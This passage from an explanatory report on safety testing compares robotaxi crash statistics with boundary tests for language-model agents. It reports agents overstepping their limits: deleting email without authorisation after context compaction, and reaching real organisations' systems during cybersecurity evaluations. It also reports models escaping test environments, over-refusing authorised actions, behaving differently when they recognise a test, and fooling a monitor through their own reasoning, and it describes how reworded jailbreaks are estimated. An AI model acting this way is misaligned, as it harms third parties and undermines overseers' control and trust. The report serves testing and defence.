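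The national rate is also a poor benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, but it covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets. When two human drivers collide, the national figures count one crash against the miles of both cars, whereas a robotaxi company's figures count one crash against only the robotaxi's miles. For crashes of all kinds, the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

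Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from crashes like these. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

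The analysis pools all of Waymo's software releases. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, using three main software versions. If the versions shared the miles equally, each drove about 39 million. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on each version's fatality rate would be 7.7 per 100 million miles, seven times the 2013 national rate. The pooled figures show the service's record so far, but for a new release Waymo relies on its safety case.

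Results for individual cities need the same care. Waymo had no serious crashes in three cities, and its analysis lists each as a 100% reduction.

| City | Miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | About 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | About 4 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
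| Atlanta | 8.6 million | About 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The result is clear in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record.

These results apply best to new cities that are similar to the five Waymo cities in the data. The benchmark human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rates in all five cities are between 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles. That consistency is encouraging for another large, warm American city. None of the five gets much snow, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in it.

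Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence counts in new conditions. In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving soon stops helping. If a vehicle moved from Phoenix to a snowy city, an assessor would have little reason to believe that the new conditions were no more dangerous, so the old miles would count for even less.

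Much of the evidence about Waymo's safety in a new city would have to come from driving there, and evidence about injuries would accumulate much faster than evidence about deaths. If human drivers there had three injury crashes per million miles and Waymo kept to its usual rate, about 3 million miles would be enough to show a difference. Showing that Waymo's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers could take 275 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo had driven in all five cities.

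## Applying the distinction to language models and agents

Waymo knows which cities its cars have driven in, so it is easy to see that they have driven in almost no snow. The developer of a language model, a system trained to continue text, has no comparable record of the conditions the model has covered. The model accepts any text, so a contract in Finnish, a chess puzzle and a string of random letters are all valid inputs. If the model works as an agent, it can also use tools such as an email account or a payment card, and its mistakes then have effects outside the conversation.

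Some researchers want to give these systems an operational design domain anyway. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 52 candidate uses in finance and calls for an agent to halt, refuse or escalate when a request falls outside the use it was assessed for. Defining the use narrows the task, but a use such as "answer questions about home loans" has no exact point where permitted requests end and forbidden ones begin. To use boundary-value analysis, a tester has to find limits in the software around the model, or impose some.

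### Limits a tester can use

Suppose the shuttle's operator gives an agent access to its customer inbox and €100 a day for spare parts.

| Limit | Just inside | Just outside | What decides the correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Payments of €100.00 today | €100.01 | Arithmetic |
| Time | A task that ends after 30 minutes | One still running a second later | A clock |
| Tools and accounts | The customer inbox | The director's inbox on the same server | An access list |
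| Context length | A session just short of the length at which the software shortens it | A session just past it | The user's instructions, which apply on both sides |
| Allowed and refused requests | How mechanics find a brake leak | How to cause one unnoticed | A written policy and someone's judgement |

The first three rows are declared limits in the ordinary sense. Context length is an internal limit that users seldom see. The last row mixes two kinds of limit, because the written policy sets one and training places the model's behaviour boundary somewhere near it.

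### Three boundary tests

An agent's spending limit is the easiest boundary to test. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, blocks a request if today's spending plus the new amount exceeds the daily budget. With a €100 budget and €60 already spent, a request for €40.00 should go through and one for €40.01 should not. The tester should then try a negative amount, two €30 requests at the same moment, and payments just before and after midnight. If the rule counts only settled payments, it could approve both €30 requests and let the agent spend €120 in total.

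An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing a negative share to another agent. That version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget, and the developers fixed both faults in the next release. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Testers can look for most faults of this type without running the language model, because the faults are in ordinary code.

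The second test concerns context length. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. When a session nears that limit, the surrounding software usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. Compaction took place at 100,000 tokens, and the next message asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

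| | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. The agent deleted data in 28 of the sessions that lost it and in two of those that kept it. The other 47 sessions lost the instruction without any harm, so a tester should read the summary as well as check the agent's actions.

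The tester would give the operator's agent a rule such as "show me every reply before sending it", fill the session to just below the compaction point, and ask the agent to continue. They would repeat the test just above that point and again after several compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that about one of a programming task's three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. For the two models with the largest context windows, starting compaction earlier or later hardly changed scores. A tester who measures only whether the agent finishes its work could easily miss the lost rules. Storing the user's rules separately and adding them back to each summary is a partial remedy, and it preserved more than 90% of them in the controlled tests by Wang and colleagues.

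The third test checks whether the agent stays within its permissions. The tester puts a part number that the agent needs in the customer inbox, then repeats the task with the number only in the director's inbox. The agent should finish the first task, but stop and ask in the second. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) has 30 security tasks of the second kind, which an agent can finish only by breaking the stated rules, so finishing one proves a violation. A second model reviews the unfinished runs, because the agent may have tried to finish by breaking the rules and failed. Each task also has a version without the rules. If the agent can't finish that version either, its failure on the restricted one may show only a lack of skill.

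In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures caused more of these violations than malicious instructions planted in the material. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study in which models blocked unauthorised actions well but often made the opposite error, refusing authorised actions that looked risky. An agent that refuses everything would pass the director's-inbox test but fail the customer-inbox test.

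A program should enforce any permission it can check, as *SudoBench* (2026) recommends. If the mail server blocks the agent's access to the director's inbox, the operator no longer depends on the agent's judgement there, and the tester can check the server directly.

### The line between allowed and refused requests

Testers can write requests in pairs, with one on each side of the refusal boundary. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request for factual or historical information with a request for something like propaganda on the same topic. These pairs resemble the older ON and OFF points, but nobody can say how far apart the two prompts are.

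The model's own boundary is also very irregular. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a model to reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A model's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another.

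The tester also needs to know which component refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would not reduce the number blocked by the filter. The refusal count also depends on how refusals are identified. A program that searched for refusal phrases counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers as refusals, while judging the whole answers gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered the question.

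### One failure in ten million requests

Suppose a model fails on one request in ten million. The chance of seeing any failures in 10,000 tests is about 0.1%, but the expected number of failures in a billion requests is 100. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the failure rate, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a rare failure can come from a rare answer to a common request as well as from a rare request. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Testing each request only once therefore misses nearly all of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

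### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a request can come close to causing a failure without causing one. Their method works as follows, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. For each test request, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
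3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate for each one S, the share of all requests that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Find the score that one request in n exceeds, by setting S to 1/n:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is p = e^(−e^(−Q)). (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed, which doesn't follow from its own line.)

Suppose 1,000 test requests give a line on which one request in 100 reaches a failure probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5, and the forecast continues like this:

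| Number of requests | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

If the developer had sampled only one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the developer can see from the forecast that 100,000 requests will probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

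Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The high average error suggests that some of the remaining 28% missed by several orders of magnitude.

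They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 requests. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. The largest deployments they checked were about three orders of magnitude bigger than the test sets, whereas going from 10,000 tests to a billion requests means extrapolating across five.

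The method also assumes that the test requests include the kinds that will cause the most trouble. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. They show that this can happen when the line bends beyond the test data, or when the test data lacks a rare and risky kind of request. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A test set can miss the person carrying a mirror in the same way.

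Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

Importance sampling can also be applied to language models. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. After correcting for this change, they matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals and uses another model to judge which answers are harmful, so errors in those judgments directly affect the estimate.

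### When isolation from the internet failed

People who test agents on dangerous tasks often rely on isolation from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a fourth incident and said that a search of roughly 481 million records had found no others as serious.

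The network didn't enforce the limit set in the instructions. A simple boundary test could have revealed this. Before each run, a program inside the environment would try to reach a harmless outside address, and the run would start only if every attempt failed. This test wouldn't cover every case. OpenAI's models had escaped a different test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which an ordinary connection check would probably have missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

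Testers therefore also need to know what a model does when a limit fails. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested an exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that they acted recklessly. The two explanations are compatible, because the open connection created the situation and the models then handled it badly.

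These figures show why a failure rate should be reported with the conditions it was measured under. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later simulated a similar situation 150 times, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The simulation rates are for runs designed to provoke the behaviour, whereas most of the runs in the first review probably never presented the models with this situation. None of these rates describes ordinary use, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise there.

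### Which methods carry over

Boundary-value analysis works well for budgets, access lists and time limits, because a program can decide the right answer. Separate safeguards also work for agents for the same reason. An operator can block the €100.01 payment without knowing why the agent requested it.

Failure-rate targets require exposure data, and a large developer can collect some for common failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the test software differed from the real service. Outsiders can use public conversations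 instead, though the average error is larger (a factor of 2.4 compared with 1.75).

The method can miss rare failures and some failures in agents. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The main study also regenerated only one reply per conversation, so it couldn't show an agent forgetting a rule several compactions later. Other methods generate their own prompts, so they don't need traffic. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that can estimate the probability of some rare behaviours from as few as 200 tests, but they warn that the results don't measure how often those behaviours occur in deployment.

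Applying the shuttle's failure budget to a language model would leave the harm per failure and future exposure uncertain, even with perfect traffic data. Nobody has a figure for how often a dangerous answer leads to a death. Future exposure is uncertain because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can spread within hours once someone posts it, whereas fallen mattresses don't become more common when the shuttle handles them badly. A one-in-ten-million request can then become common, so a rate measured before release is a poor guide to how often attackers will send it.

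The oracle is often weak as well. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, a language model, would have caught the most serious of the four incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. An oracle that relies on the system's own account of events can repeat the system's mistakes, so testers should run it both with and without that account.

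Language models can often recognise a test, a problem with no close equivalent on a test track. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result overstates its safety. A bad result can also understate it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem for chat, since GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. For agents, testers must also reproduce the files, accounts and network services that the agent would find in real use.
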